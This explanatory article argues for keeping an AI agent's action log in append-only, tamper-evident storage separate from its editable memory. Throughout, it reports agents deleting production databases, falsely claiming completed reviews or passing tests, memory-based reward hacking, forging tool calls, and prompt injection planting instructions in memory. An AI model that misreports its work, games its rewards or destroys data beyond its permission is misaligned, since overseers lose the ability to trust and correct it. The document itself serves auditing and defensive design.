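# Keeping an AI Agent's Action Log Separate from Its Memory

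## An agent's action log and its memory

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. Companies use agents to write code, operate websites and run servers, and one job can last hours or days. The action log records the commands the agent issued, the results that came back and the approvals people gave. The agent's memory consists of notes it writes so that it can resume the work after an interruption. A design rule borrowed from computer security is to store the two separately and let the agent change only its memory. A developer in a hurry can easily keep both in one folder, since they describe the same job.

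### The parts of an agent

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a short word or a piece of one) at a time. Between calls it retains nothing of the job except what other software feeds back to it, and it cannot open a file or query a database by itself. To act, it produces a tool call, a short structured message that names a tool and supplies the arguments. Anthropic's *Memory tool* documents a format for the company's Claude models in which the message contains an identifier, the tool's name and an input. Another program performs the operation and returns the result under the same identifier. A trustworthy log is possible because the model only requests operations, and the separate program that performs them can record what it did.

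That program is called the harness. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) uses the word for all the code that runs between model calls. This code parses and runs the tool calls, formats the results, assembles the next prompt, shortens the history, and reads and writes memory. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses "harness" more narrowly, for the loop that calls the model and routes its tool calls, and uses "sandbox" for the separate environment where the model's code runs. By either definition, the harness is conventional software that its programmers can read and test line by line.

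Each time the harness calls the model, it has to send everything the model should take into account, but the model can accept only a limited amount of text at once. This limit is called the context window. The transcript is the full text of one session, including its messages, tool calls and results. On a long job, the transcript outgrows the context window, and the harness can no longer send all of it.

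Compaction deals with the overflow by replacing older parts of the conversation with a shorter version. In Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, the model writes this version as a summary, and the company recommends keeping the context small partly because answers get worse as a conversation grows. OpenAI's developer documentation gives an example that starts compaction at 200,000 tokens and produces an encrypted item, "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". Neither is adequate as a record of events, because the summary is the model's own account and an auditor cannot read the encrypted item. The original messages survive only if some other component has stored them.

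An agent's memory is the information that carries over when a session ends. Anthropic implements it as a directory of files that the model can request to view, create, edit, rename or delete. A standing instruction tells the model to check the directory first, record its progress, and assume that its context "might be reset at any moment". Anthropic also suggests a prompt that asks the model to keep the directory up to date and allows it to delete files that are no longer relevant. These notes have to be editable because a stale note misleads the model in the next session. For long software projects, Anthropic's documentation recommends keeping a "progress log" in the directory, which the model reads at the start of each session and updates at the end. Despite its name, this file is memory because the model writes it and can rewrite it.

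The transcript is a harder case because it can look like an action log and sometimes serves as one. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes each session in the company's hosted agent service as an append-only log of every model call, tool call and result, from which a developer can reconstruct the run. If the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last event. Anthropic promises that this log will be durable and available to query, which helps with recovery, but does not promise that forged entries can be detected. And in the harnesses that Shah and Kathrotia describe, a rollback (returning the agent to an earlier state after a mistake) cuts the abandoned turns out of the transcript. An action log has to keep those turns because an investigator may need them.

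### A migration that went wrong

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to carry out a database migration (a change to the layout of a live database). The `customers` table holds the names, e-mail addresses and postal addresses of 48,210 people, and the agent has to move the postal addresses into a separate table. The agent has tested the change on `customers_tmp`, a scratch copy of a hundred rows, and its last step is to delete that copy. It deletes `customers` instead, and then updates its notes.

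| Entry and time (UTC) | Action log, which the harness writes | Agent memory, which the agent writes |
|---|---|---|
| 117, 14:02:05 | Approval: engineer permits migration 42 on the production database | |
| 118, 14:02:09 | Tool call: `CREATE TABLE addresses (...)`. Result: success | |
| 119, 14:02:40 | Tool call: `INSERT INTO addresses SELECT ... FROM customers`. Result: 48,210 rows added | |
| 120, 14:03:12 | Tool call: `DROP TABLE customers`. Result: success | |
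| 121, 14:03:30 | Tool call: create `/memories/progress.md`. Result: file created | "Migration completed. Addresses now in their own table, scratch copy removed. Next: update the sign-up form." |

An engineer who reads only the right-hand column will think nothing went wrong. The agent's next session will think so too, and will start work on the sign-up form even though the application's customer records are gone. Entry 120 contains the exact command that removed them. An error alert would not have caught the problem, because the database did what the command asked and reported success. The agent may not have meant to deceive anyone, and may have written down the step it intended to take.

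The example is invented, but similar accidents have happened. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, reported that the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost a live website and a database holding years of course data while a coding agent was updating the site. A set-up error on a new laptop had caused the automation to misidentify the real system. Grigorev recovered the data with help from his cloud provider. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, describes a faster and worse loss at a rental management platform, with a 30-hour outage.

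The false note is the less typical part. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), an article in the Russian trade press, describes a July 2026 case in which an agent mistook a live database for the test one and then reported its own error. A Replit agent also admitted, when its user questioned it, that it had deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. But according to Fortune (2025), it then told him that a rollback would not work, and he recovered the data himself. He could not tell from the agent's account alone that it was right about the deletion but wrong about the rollback.

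### The rule

An agent's action log should be in append-only, tamper-evident storage that the agent cannot write to, while its memory should remain editable. Append-only storage accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to existing ones. Tamper-evident storage makes later changes detectable.

The sentence sets out two separate requirements for the log. The first, known as write isolation, is that neither the model nor any code it runs can write to the log. The agent still influences the contents, since its commands appear there word for word, but it cannot insert an entry of its own or remove one. The second requirement covers everyone and everything else that might change the log, such as a database administrator, an intruder with stolen credentials, a faulty clean-up script, or the company itself after an embarrassing incident. Some of them will always have enough access to alter the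 stored data, so the second requirement is only that a check can detect any alteration.

Shah and Kathrotia match a mechanism to each demand. Write isolation blocks direct edits by the agent, and signed, hash-chained logs make tampering and deletion detectable. They set aside the case of an operator who can rewrite the whole store. Each mechanism is weak without the other. If the log is only isolated, the agent cannot edit it, but an administrator can change an entry without leaving a trace. If the log is tamper-evident but kept in the agent's working directory, a check could reveal damage but could not restore lost entries.

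Security engineers have long held that an audited program should not write its own audit trail. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), devotes a control named AU-9 to protecting audit records. The control addresses the risk that people who have privileged access to a system, and who are also the subject of an audit, may switch off the logging or modify the records. Its remedies include storing the records on a physically different system, so that a break-in to one does not also compromise the other, and requiring two people to approve any deletion. The catalogue refers to individuals and roles, but an agent that holds a production database password fits the description well enough, because it is both a privileged user and the subject of the audit.

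Shah and Kathrotia say that an agent harness must keep the active approvals and the append-only audit log in a separate store that the agent cannot modify. Evidence is not safe in the environment or persistent memory, because the agent can modify both, or in the transcript, because a rollback shortens it. They also have harness code write every record, because the model may misreport what it read or why it acted. Their rule still lets the agent edit its memory, whereas DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks*, would forbid that too.

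### Tamper evidence, hashes and signatures

"Tamper-evident" is a weaker claim than "tamper-proof". Smith (2011), in *Tamper Evidence*, an encyclopedia entry about physical devices, remarks that engineers tend to regard "tamper-proof" as an aspiration and speak instead of tamper resistance, detection, response and evidence. The standard example of evidence is a security seal, which an intruder has to break to get inside. The seal does not stop the intruder, and it helps only if someone later inspects it. Smith adds that seals are often easy to defeat. Like a seal, a tamper-evident log cannot prevent or undo an alteration, and it gives no warning until somebody runs the check. It relies on two cryptographic tools instead of a physical seal.

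A cryptographic hash function turns a text of any length into a short, fixed-length fingerprint called a digest. NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2015) specifies several such functions, with digests of 160 to 512 bits. They are useful here because, by NIST's definition, nobody can feasibly construct a text to match a given digest or find two different texts with the same digest. Any change to the text will almost certainly produce a different digest. Someone who wanted to hide the accident in the example could add four characters to entry 120, so that it read `DROP TABLE customers_tmp`. The altered entry would look innocent, but its digest would no longer match the one on file.

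Computing a hash requires no secret, so anyone who can alter an entry can also replace its hash with a new one, unless the old hash is stored out of their reach. Linking the entries into a hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the one before, makes this substitution more laborious but doesn't prevent it.

A digital signature adds a secret, the private key, which the signer uses to compute a value from the text, usually from its digest. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the value was computed from that text with that private key, but cannot produce a valid signature for another text. According to NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, a signature reveals unauthorized changes, identifies the signer, and can serve as evidence before a third party. If the harness signs entry 120, an administrator without the private key can still damage the entry but cannot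 forge a replacement. A signature does not show that the text is true, because a harness with a bug will also sign wrong entries.

### Audit logs and debugging traces

Most teams that run agents already collect a trace, a timed record of model calls and tool calls that developers consult when something breaks or runs slowly. A trace seldom holds enough to serve as the action log, though the two may draw on the same events. The action log is an audit log, so people who may not trust each other must be able to use it to settle questions, possibly months later.

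Part of the shortfall is missing content. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that records a database call but omits the query and the data returned, so nobody can reconstruct the call. If the harness in the migration example had logged only "SQL tool, success" for entry 120, the worst command of the day would look like the ones before it. Missing approvals cause a similar problem. Suppose the company has a rule that no one may delete a production table without an engineer's consent. If the log has no field for approvals, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent complied. Nian and colleagues classify such a rule as undecidable from the record, and logging more events of the same kind does not help. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which researchers replayed existing agent runs through an automatic rule checker and found that the logs rarely included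 approvals and never included timestamps.

The remaining shortfall is in protection. Developers can reasonably trim or reformat a trace to make it easier to use, but NIST asks that tools for summarising and reporting audit records leave the original content and time order unaltered. Nian and colleagues grade a record's integrity on four levels: no protection, append-only, hash-chained, and signed. An ordinary database table that its owner can edit is at the lowest level, even if it is easy to search. Tamper evidence in the sense of the rule begins at the third level. Only two of the agent auditing approaches they surveyed offered any tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records. The scale doesn't cover who can reach the record, so a log could earn the top grade even if its signing key were in a directory that the agent can read.

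## Why an agent's own account cannot serve as the record

The case for a separate log rests on four claims. People sometimes need to establish afterwards what an agent did. The agent's own account is wrong often enough to matter. The agent, or somebody who directs it, may benefit from a wrong account. And a record will not settle a dispute if one party can change it.

An agent describes what it did in two places, the final message to its user and the notes in its memory. Researchers have mostly studied final messages, which are easier to collect, so applying their figures to memory notes is an extrapolation. It seems reasonable, since the same model writes both from the same context.

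### Looking back at what an agent did

Nobody can watch an agent through a job that lasts all night. DeChant expects that people will have to rely on some memory of the agent's actions instead, and points out that explaining why an agent did something requires an accurate history of what it did. Anthropic had to look back at what its Claude models had done after several cybersecurity incidents involving them. It gave METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, access to transcripts, including some from outside the incident period. Anthropic's own investigation found that Claude had tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. An agent that mistakes a real system for a test one is likely to repeat the mistake in its account of what it did.

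An engineer can often inspect the result rather than the history. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) quotes a user who made a habit of reviewing the changed lines of code instead of trusting the agent's summary. This is usually enough for an edit to a few files, but it would not be in the migration example. The database would show that `customers` is gone, but not whether the agent, an engineer or a clean-up script removed it, or whether the approval at 14:02:05 covered the deletion. Other actions, such as reading a confidential file, may leave nothing to inspect.

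Even a saved conversation may not show why an agent's report was wrong. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied developers' exchanges with coding agents and could not determine the cause of about 48% of the inaccurate progress reports they found. They recommend recording more, such as snapshots of the project's state.

Few people will read a log on an ordinary day. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) cites interviews in which developers described their oversight as spot checks and rules of thumb. People mostly need a log after something has gone wrong, and by then it is too late to start recording.

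### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, the Replit agent described earlier deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur who was trying out the company's product. Fortune reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin questioned the agent and posted its answers, some of which were true.

| What the agent told Lemkin | What other evidence showed |
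|---|---|
| It had run unauthorised commands and deleted the database. | Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database. |
| It had destroyed every version of the database, so a rollback was impossible. | Lemkin recovered the data and posted that the rollback had worked. |
| The unit tests (automatic checks on small pieces of code) had passed. | Lemkin posted that this was false. He caught the problem when a batch job failed. |
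| It had panicked when its queries came back empty. | Nothing outside the agent's own text bears on this. |

LatestLY reproduced Lemkin's post about the rollback, and California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* quoted him on the unit tests. The news site The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that also reverses changes to the database. Lemkin could have used that guide to correct the agent if he had thought to doubt what it told him. He later told Fortune that he would now doubt the agent.

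None of this evidence is an action log, so readers cannot check the order of the commands or what information the agent had when it issued them. Fortune relied on Lemkin's posts and Masad's reply. Second-hand summaries have since added errors. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), a partly AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, refers to "permanent data loss", although the data was recovered.

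Masad announced several safeguards, including the automatic separation of development and production databases and a planning-only mode for the agent. These should make a similar accident less likely, but they would not make the agent's account of the next one any more accurate.

### How often the accounts are wrong

One incident does not show how common the problem is. The most direct measurement comes from *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026), which gave twelve models five file-review jobs, such as checking a payments service before release or vetting a set of mathematical proofs. The files for each job fitted within every model's context window, and the instructions did not encourage false claims. The researchers captured all tool calls and results, so they knew exactly what each agent had read. They counted a file as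 touched if the agent had received even one line unique to it. A separate language model then compared the agent's final response with the list of untouched files.

In 774 of the 1,140 runs (67.9%), the agent left at least one file entirely unread. It claimed a complete review in 409 of those runs, did not mention the gap in 213, and disclosed it in only 152. Smyth and colleagues count both the false claims and the omissions as misleading, which gives their headline figure of 80.4% of incomplete runs. The false claims alone account for 52.8%. That is still high for anyone deciding whether to believe a report, because even if the agent had also claimed a complete review in all 366 runs where it read at least part of every file, more than half of its claims of complete review would have been false.

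Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed even more, 76.8%, but their users would at least have known to look again.

These rates do not describe ordinary work. The researchers made the jobs long and scattered the evidence across many files, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. They refined the jobs mainly by testing them on Claude Opus. The experiment also covers only claims about which files an agent had read, so it does not measure how often an agent misreports a database command.

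Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied 5,851 real sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' work with coding agents. They compared the agent's stated plan, its final report and the log of its tool calls. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions in the log. A language model that saw only the report reconstructed the mix of actions poorly, scoring 0.20 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Much of this is because reports are short. The median session had 59 actions, while the median report made four claims. A short report can be honest and still leave out most of what an investigator would want.

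The same study looked at what happens when an agent departs from its plan. The researchers reduced plans, reports and logs to sequences of six types of action, such as reading, writing and executing. They then calculated the fraction of the report's sequence that appears in the same order in the plan, and subtracted the fraction that appears in the same order in the log. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but instead reads two files, edits one and stops. If it reports an edit and a test run, all of the report matches the plan and half matches the log, so the difference is +0.5.

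Across 2,327 sessions the median difference was zero, so reports were not generally biased towards the plan. But the difference rose as agents strayed further from their plans (rank correlation 0.55). When an agent had abandoned its plan, its report tended to shift back towards the plan. Part of the correlation may come from the arithmetic, because a log with few types of action will match both the plan and the report badly. The measure also ignores the target of each action. It treats deleting `customers` and deleting `customers_tmp` as the same type of command, so it would not have caught the false note in the migration example.

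Some claims in these sessions had no support in the log. One agent reported "All tests pass" although it had only run text searches over the test files. Another reported sending its changes to the shared repository, but the log contained no command that would have sent them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a language model judge whether the log supported each claim, but it agreed with a human coder on only 56% of a sample of 99. When the two disagreed, the model was usually too generous to the agent. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusion from the model's overall figure of 35.3% unsupported.

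Tang and colleagues looked for false reports in developers' complaints instead. They used a language model to search 20,574 sessions for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or pushed back. It found 16,118, and human reviewers judged 93% of a sample to be genuine. In 22.58% of the episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, typically by announcing success or completion too early. This figure is a share of complaints, so it doesn't measure how likely a given report is to be false. It omits false reports that developers didn't notice or that they fixed without comment. It also isn't independent of the previous study's results, because 5,785 of the sessions came from SWE-chat too.

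Mittal and colleagues searched 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities and found 6,623 cases in which an agent had handled a task in a way its user did not expect. In 679 of these (10.3%), the agent had misreported its actions, according to the user. One user discovered that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting otherwise. The researchers had no logs to check these accounts against. People also tend to post about what surprises or annoys them. When the researchers asked 73 experienced users which failures they had encountered, the resulting ranking was unrelated to the one from Reddit.

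There is no good estimate of how often agents misreport their work in general. But the evidence shows that they do it in ordinary use, and often on long reviews, which is enough reason not to treat an agent's account as the record.

### Whether newer models are honest enough

The problem may disappear by itself. Tang and colleagues found that complaints of all kinds became less frequent per developer message between February 2025 and April 2026. *Section 4a* summarizes the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, in which Anthropic describes its tests of the model. According to this online summary, the model made far fewer misleading claims about its own actions than earlier models had.

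Developers now test for this behaviour explicitly. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's cards for the Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours OpenAI found in coding traffic. The automated behaviour audit in a June 2026 Anthropic card includes a section on misleading users.

The results since April have been uneven. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. In September, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models". In the file-review experiment, once an agent had left files unread, the more capable models in the Claude and GPT families were about as likely to mislead as the less capable ones. To reduce false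 claims, OpenAI had earlier trained a model on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models were misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

Delegation did not help. In a further 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents, which are agents that the first agent starts to do part of the work. Agents with subagents covered more files, but when their reviews were still incomplete, they failed to disclose this in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

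The experiment tested Fable 5, and the newest models may do better. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared in November, two months after the experiment. But good scores in system cards are becoming harder to interpret because models increasingly recognise tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a forum post by cheema (2026), cites a finding from the Mythos 5.2 card that in 43% of audit transcripts, evidence from inside the model suggested it had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice. The card contains little information about how the model's behaviour changed as a result.

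Even if some future model gave a false account only once in a thousand jobs, a company that ran ten thousand jobs a month would still receive about ten false accounts, and nothing in the text would distinguish them from the true ones. Somebody would also have to compare a large number of accounts with an independent record to learn that rate. Smyth and colleagues could measure honesty only because they had captured the tool calls.

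### When a wrong report costs little

The data from Tang and colleagues also provide the best argument that this hardly matters. In 90.50% of their episodes, the developer lost only time, effort or some trust in the agent. The damage was hard to reverse in 11 of 16,118 episodes. A developer who reads "done" and then finds the feature broken will ask again.

This is a good reason not to make engineers read the log after every routine job, but a weaker reason not to keep one. The percentages cover all kinds of failure in the study, and false reports were a minority of them. They also leave out failures that no developer noticed in time to complain about. The language model judged severity less reliably than anything else it assessed, matching the human experts in 64% of cases. Keeping the harm low also depended on people. The developer had to push back in 91.49% of the cases where the conversation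 showed that a problem had been resolved. Tang and colleagues doubt that this kind of supervision will last as agents work for longer periods in the background.

Rare cases can also be the ones that need a record. Five of the 11 hard-to-reverse episodes affected systems outside the project, and another four affected the project itself, through acts such as publishing a release without confirmation. Mittal and colleagues found that users generally rated the failures they expected to be hardest to notice as the most serious, and misreported actions were among them. Users who had experienced a failure rated it less serious than those who had only imagined it, so the ratings may overstate the harm. They still suggest that a developer's quick check will miss some of the reports that matter most.

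### Who gains from a false account

Protecting the record becomes important when somebody stands to gain from changing it. If agents only made honest mistakes, a second account from the harness would be enough, and it would need less protection.

DeChant describes how an agent could learn to do this itself. In reinforcement learning, a training program gives the model a numerical reward after each attempt and adjusts it to make whatever it did in high-scoring attempts more likely. Suppose the reward depends on a performance report that the agent compiles from its own memory. The agent is told to repair 40 failing tests, repairs 31, and notes the number. It can now raise its score by repairing the other nine, which may take hours, or by changing "31" to "40" in its notes, which takes one tool call. If it happens to make the edit in some attempts, those attempts earn the full reward and training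 reinforces the edit, even if the agent never planned to deceive anyone. DeChant calls this a memory-based form of reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing the work it should measure.

DeChant presents this as a possibility and reports no experiment. He proposes stopping agents from editing their memories at all. Calculating the reward from a log of test results would also remove the benefit of editing the notes, while leaving the memory editable. Agents could still take other shortcuts. In the study by Mittal and colleagues, one user asked an agent to make failing tests pass, and the agent marked them to be skipped.

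Users have already complained of something close to DeChant's case. One team scored a customer-support agent on how quickly it resolved tickets, using a record that the agent itself wrote. The agent began to mark tickets as resolved before customers had confirmed that their problems were fixed. Smyth and colleagues mention two further examples. OpenAI attributed false claims by its o3 model to automatic graders that had rewarded attempts that only looked successful. METR found clear signs of forged tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts from an incident in which agents expected a scorer to read what they had done.

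People can also gain from a false account. A contractor who charges for each completed migration could instruct an agent to describe every migration as complete. An agent's willingness to obey would then make its account less reliable. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 more often complied when a deployer used the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) to ask it to assert something it knew to be false.

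Most false reports are probably mistakes rather than deception. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined scientific papers that AI agents had written about their own experiments. An automated judge passed only 21 of 135 papers on integrity, although a second judge, tried on 30 of them, passed twice as many as the first. The researchers also traced 256 numerical claims by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, measurement or run. The agent in the migration example made a similar mistake when it attached a real deletion to the wrong table. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no long-running strategic deception.

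This evidence makes deliberate falsification look rare for now, but the incentive remains because it comes from the way people train and pay for agents. A check that only searched the agent's output for each number would have accepted 87% to 95% of the misattributed ones, so a log has to tie each result to the command that produced it.

### A record that one side can edit

In the migration example, the company might blame the agent's supplier for the lost table, and the supplier might reply that an engineer told the agent to delete it. The agent's memory contains the line "Engineer approved deletion of old table", which we would expect if an engineer did approve it. But if the agent could write anything to its memory, the line might also be there if nobody approved the deletion. A record is evidence for a claim only to the extent that it would probably look different if the claim were false.

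An editable record is a problem even when nobody has altered it. The supplier may be telling the truth, but cannot show a customer who doubts it that the note is exactly as the agent first wrote it.

People often rely on records kept by interested parties, such as company accounts and ships' logs. Company accounts are credible partly because an auditor can compare them with bank statements the company did not write, and partly because a manager who falsifies them risks prison. An agent faces no such penalty, so its notes can be credible in the same way only if there is an independent record to compare them with. For most of what an agent does, that record would have to be the action log.

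The Replit case suggests that an agent's confession is no safer to trust than its denial. The agent also confessed to destroying every version of the database, which it had not done. People seldom invent facts that damage them, but the agent had nothing to lose by exaggerating. A user who wanted to recover the data would have been better off with a denial, if he felt obliged to check it.

The same reasoning applies to the company that runs the harness, which may be in dispute with a customer, a supplier or a regulator. Write isolation does not reassure those parties unless the log is also tamper-evident.

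## One store or two

An agent's notes cannot serve as evidence if the agent can change them. One remedy is to prevent the agent from changing them, so that a single store can be both record and memory. DeChant recommends something close to this. Anthropic's hosted agents instead have two stores, a fixed log and a set of editable notes. Several recent systems keep a single append-only log and compute the agent's memory from it.

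### A memory the agent cannot edit

DeChant is concerned with episodic memory, which is memory of particular events in which the agent took part. The proposal has four principles:

1. People should be able to interpret the memories, either directly, as text or images, or through accurate summaries and answers to questions.
2. Users should be able to add and delete memories.
3. The memories should be in a format that lets users detach them from the rest of the system.
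4. The agent itself should not be able to add, delete or change memories.

Users can delete a detachable memory by removing a file, but researchers still have no consistently reliable way to remove information from a model's trained weights. Users might delete a memory to protect their privacy or a trade secret. They might also add a memory of something the agent never did, as an example to follow or a mistake to avoid. The ban on editing by the agent is meant to keep the memories accurate and prevent the reward hacking described earlier.

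DeChant admits "some tension" between letting users change the memories easily and keeping them intact. The proposal lets users edit the memories and bars the agent from doing so, which works as long as the agent is the only party anyone distrusts. But the store would not settle a dispute between the user and the agent's supplier, because the user could have changed it.

An advantage of a single store is that an engineer who inspects it sees the same memories the agent will use in its next session. With two stores, she could check the log carefully and still miss a bad note in the agent's memory.

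But if the agent cannot add memories, some other component has to form them. DeChant expects that component to compress the raw records, because they would be too large to search and use. In the migration example, a harness that copied entry 120 word for word would have given the next session the right table name. A second model that summarised the session might have repeated the agent's mistake. Even after finding the table missing, the agent could not have corrected the summary and would have had to wait for a person to do it.

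The ban is easiest to accept for memories of events, because a record that the agent ran a certain command at 14:03 stays true. But much of what agents store goes out of date. For example, the note "Next: update the sign-up form" stops being true once somebody updates the form.

### Why notes have to change

*TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) measures what happens when memories go out of date and nothing removes them. In the main test, an agent chooses a tool for each of 160 tasks, and a hidden setting determines which tool will work. The agent remembers which tools succeeded on which type of task. At one stage the setting reverses, and the remembered tools fail. The researchers ran this test with 50 different random seeds, then repeated it with real files. They also tested reversed user preferences and used an existing benchmark of questions about facts that later statements replace.

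The table gives success rates during the reversal and, in the last row, the share of benchmark questions answered correctly.

| Test | Every memory stays in use | No memory | New entry overwrites old | TEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tools | 21.0% | 30.9% | 21.0% | 95.0% |
| Real files | 20.3% | 29.8% | 20.3% | 95.0% |
| User preferences | 13.8% | 83.7% | not given | 87.2% |
| Replaced facts | 58.3% | not given | 89.0% | 89.0% |

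After the reversal, an agent that kept using all its memories succeeded about a third less often than an agent with no memory. The stale memory was still relevant to the task, so the agent kept retrieving it, following it, and failing in the same way.

The overwriting column shows that editing memories does not always help. In the tool tests, overwriting did no better than keeping everything. The rule replaced a memory only when the agent had a new success to record, and an agent that keeps choosing the old tool seldom has one. Overwriting worked well on the benchmark because the new fact was given as a plain statement.

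TEPA, the researchers' own method, also withdraws a memory when evidence accumulates against it. If *s* observations agree with the memory and *f* conflict with it, TEPA estimates its reliability as (*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2), and withdraws it if the estimate is below 0.3 after at least five observations. This test alone would be slow, since a memory with ten agreeing observations would need 25 conflicting ones before the estimate fell below 0.3, to 11/37. TEPA therefore applies a second test to recent observations only, once there are at least three, and withdraws the memory if fewer than 34% of them agree with it.

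In the tool and preference tests, fixed programs made the choices, not language models, so the results show what happens when an agent follows its memory. A language model might try something else after repeated failures. But a language model did answer the benchmark questions, and keeping every fact in use still lowered its score by about 31 percentage points. Over the whole preference test, TEPA did no better than having no memory, and it scored only 4% on benchmark questions that required combining several facts.

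Zhou and colleagues move the withdrawn memories to an archive, where an auditor can still find them but the agent normally cannot. The damage in their tests therefore came from showing old entries to the agent, not from storing them. This counts against using a raw log as memory, but not against computing memory from a log.

### Lost sources and planted notes

Revision can also remove information that the agent needs in a later session. Memory systems commonly use a language model to merge and rewrite notes, a process called consolidation. Suppose the agent in the migration example had suggested deleting leftover tables after every migration, and the engineer had not replied. A consolidated note might read "Delete leftover tables after every migration". In the next session, the agent would have no way to know that this was its own suggestion, and might treat it as a standing instruction.

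Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, call this authority collapse. They built 350 pairs of conversations from customer-service records. The two conversations in each pair contained the same claim, but in one the user stated it and in the other it came from a source that could not authorise the action, such as a tool result or the assistant. They then had seven language models consolidate the conversations under seven sets of instructions, most of them adapted from widely used memory systems. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least one unauthorised claim ended up looking authorised. The remaining combination avoided the error only because it saved none of those claims.

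A combination counted towards the 48 even if it made the mistake only once in 350 cases, so that figure measures how widespread the problem is but gives little indication of how often it occurs. On average, the models gave false authority to 17.8% of the unauthorised claims, kept 8.2% with their source, and left out the rest. When a model saved such a claim, it lost the source about two times in three.

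The loss affected later actions. Zhan and colleagues gave agents memories without their sources, along with a task that depended on them. The agents acted in 50.3% of cases where nobody had authorised the action and in 49.4% of cases where the user had, so they evidently could not tell the cases apart. Naming the source in the text of the memory reduced unauthorised actions only to 40.5%, while attaching a separate label stating the memory's authority reduced them to 5.8%.

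The researchers supplied those labels. In a more realistic test, a model assigned them automatically, and unauthorised actions fell from 59 in 350 to none, with almost no change in how often the agent completed authorised tasks. The test used a single pipeline, built from the components that had done best in validation, so other systems may not do as well. The labels also follow a policy that only the user's own words authorise an action, and another company might choose a different policy.

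A consolidated note is poor evidence of who asked for what. If it replaced the only copy of the conversation, nobody could recover the source. A separate log would still contain the original remark and identify the speaker.

Some false notes come from web pages, e-mails or documents that the agent reads. Their text enters the same context as the agent's instructions, and the model does not reliably distinguish the two. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, which means planting text that the model takes for an instruction or an established fact. If the model copies that text into its memory, the agent finds what looks like one of its own notes in the next session, with no sign that it came from an outside source. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment by Zou and colleagues in which a web agent read one manipulated product page, saved the planted instructions, and later recalled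 them on other websites.

Screening the current prompt may not catch a malicious note in memory, because an attacker may have planted it long before it takes effect. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) lists such delayed activation among the risks of persistent state. The paper classifies 435 works on the subject and finds that researchers have focused more on accumulating and retrieving stored information than on governing or repairing it.

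DeChant's ban on editing would stop the agent from saving a planted note directly, but the same content could still enter memory through another model that reads the same page to form the memories. A separate log doesn't prevent the attack either. But if it includes full tool results, it will contain both the page and the command that saved the note, so an investigator can trace where the note came from.

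### Anthropic's two stores

Anthropic's hosted service, Managed Agents, uses two stores. It keeps the session log outside both the harness and the sandbox. An early version ran all three in one container (an isolated package of software that runs as a unit), so when a container failed, the session was lost. Now the harness sends each event to the log as it happens and can later fetch any part of the log, for instance to recover messages that compaction has removed from the model's context.

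The notes are in memory stores, which Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes as collections of text files. Each store appears as a directory inside the sandbox, and the agent edits it with the same tools it uses for other files. Several sessions can share a store. Every change creates a new, immutable version of the file. According to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, developers can see which agent and session a memory came from and go back to an earlier version. They can also redact old versions.

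This arrangement satisfies most of DeChant's principles. The memories are readable text, and developers can edit them or detach a store from an agent between sessions. The agent can write to its stores by default, but a developer can make any of them read-only. Anthropic recommends read-only access for reference material and any store the agent doesn't need to change, and warns that injected content in a writable store will look like trusted memory to later sessions. A company could follow DeChant by making its coding standards read-only, but still let the agent edit its own progress notes.

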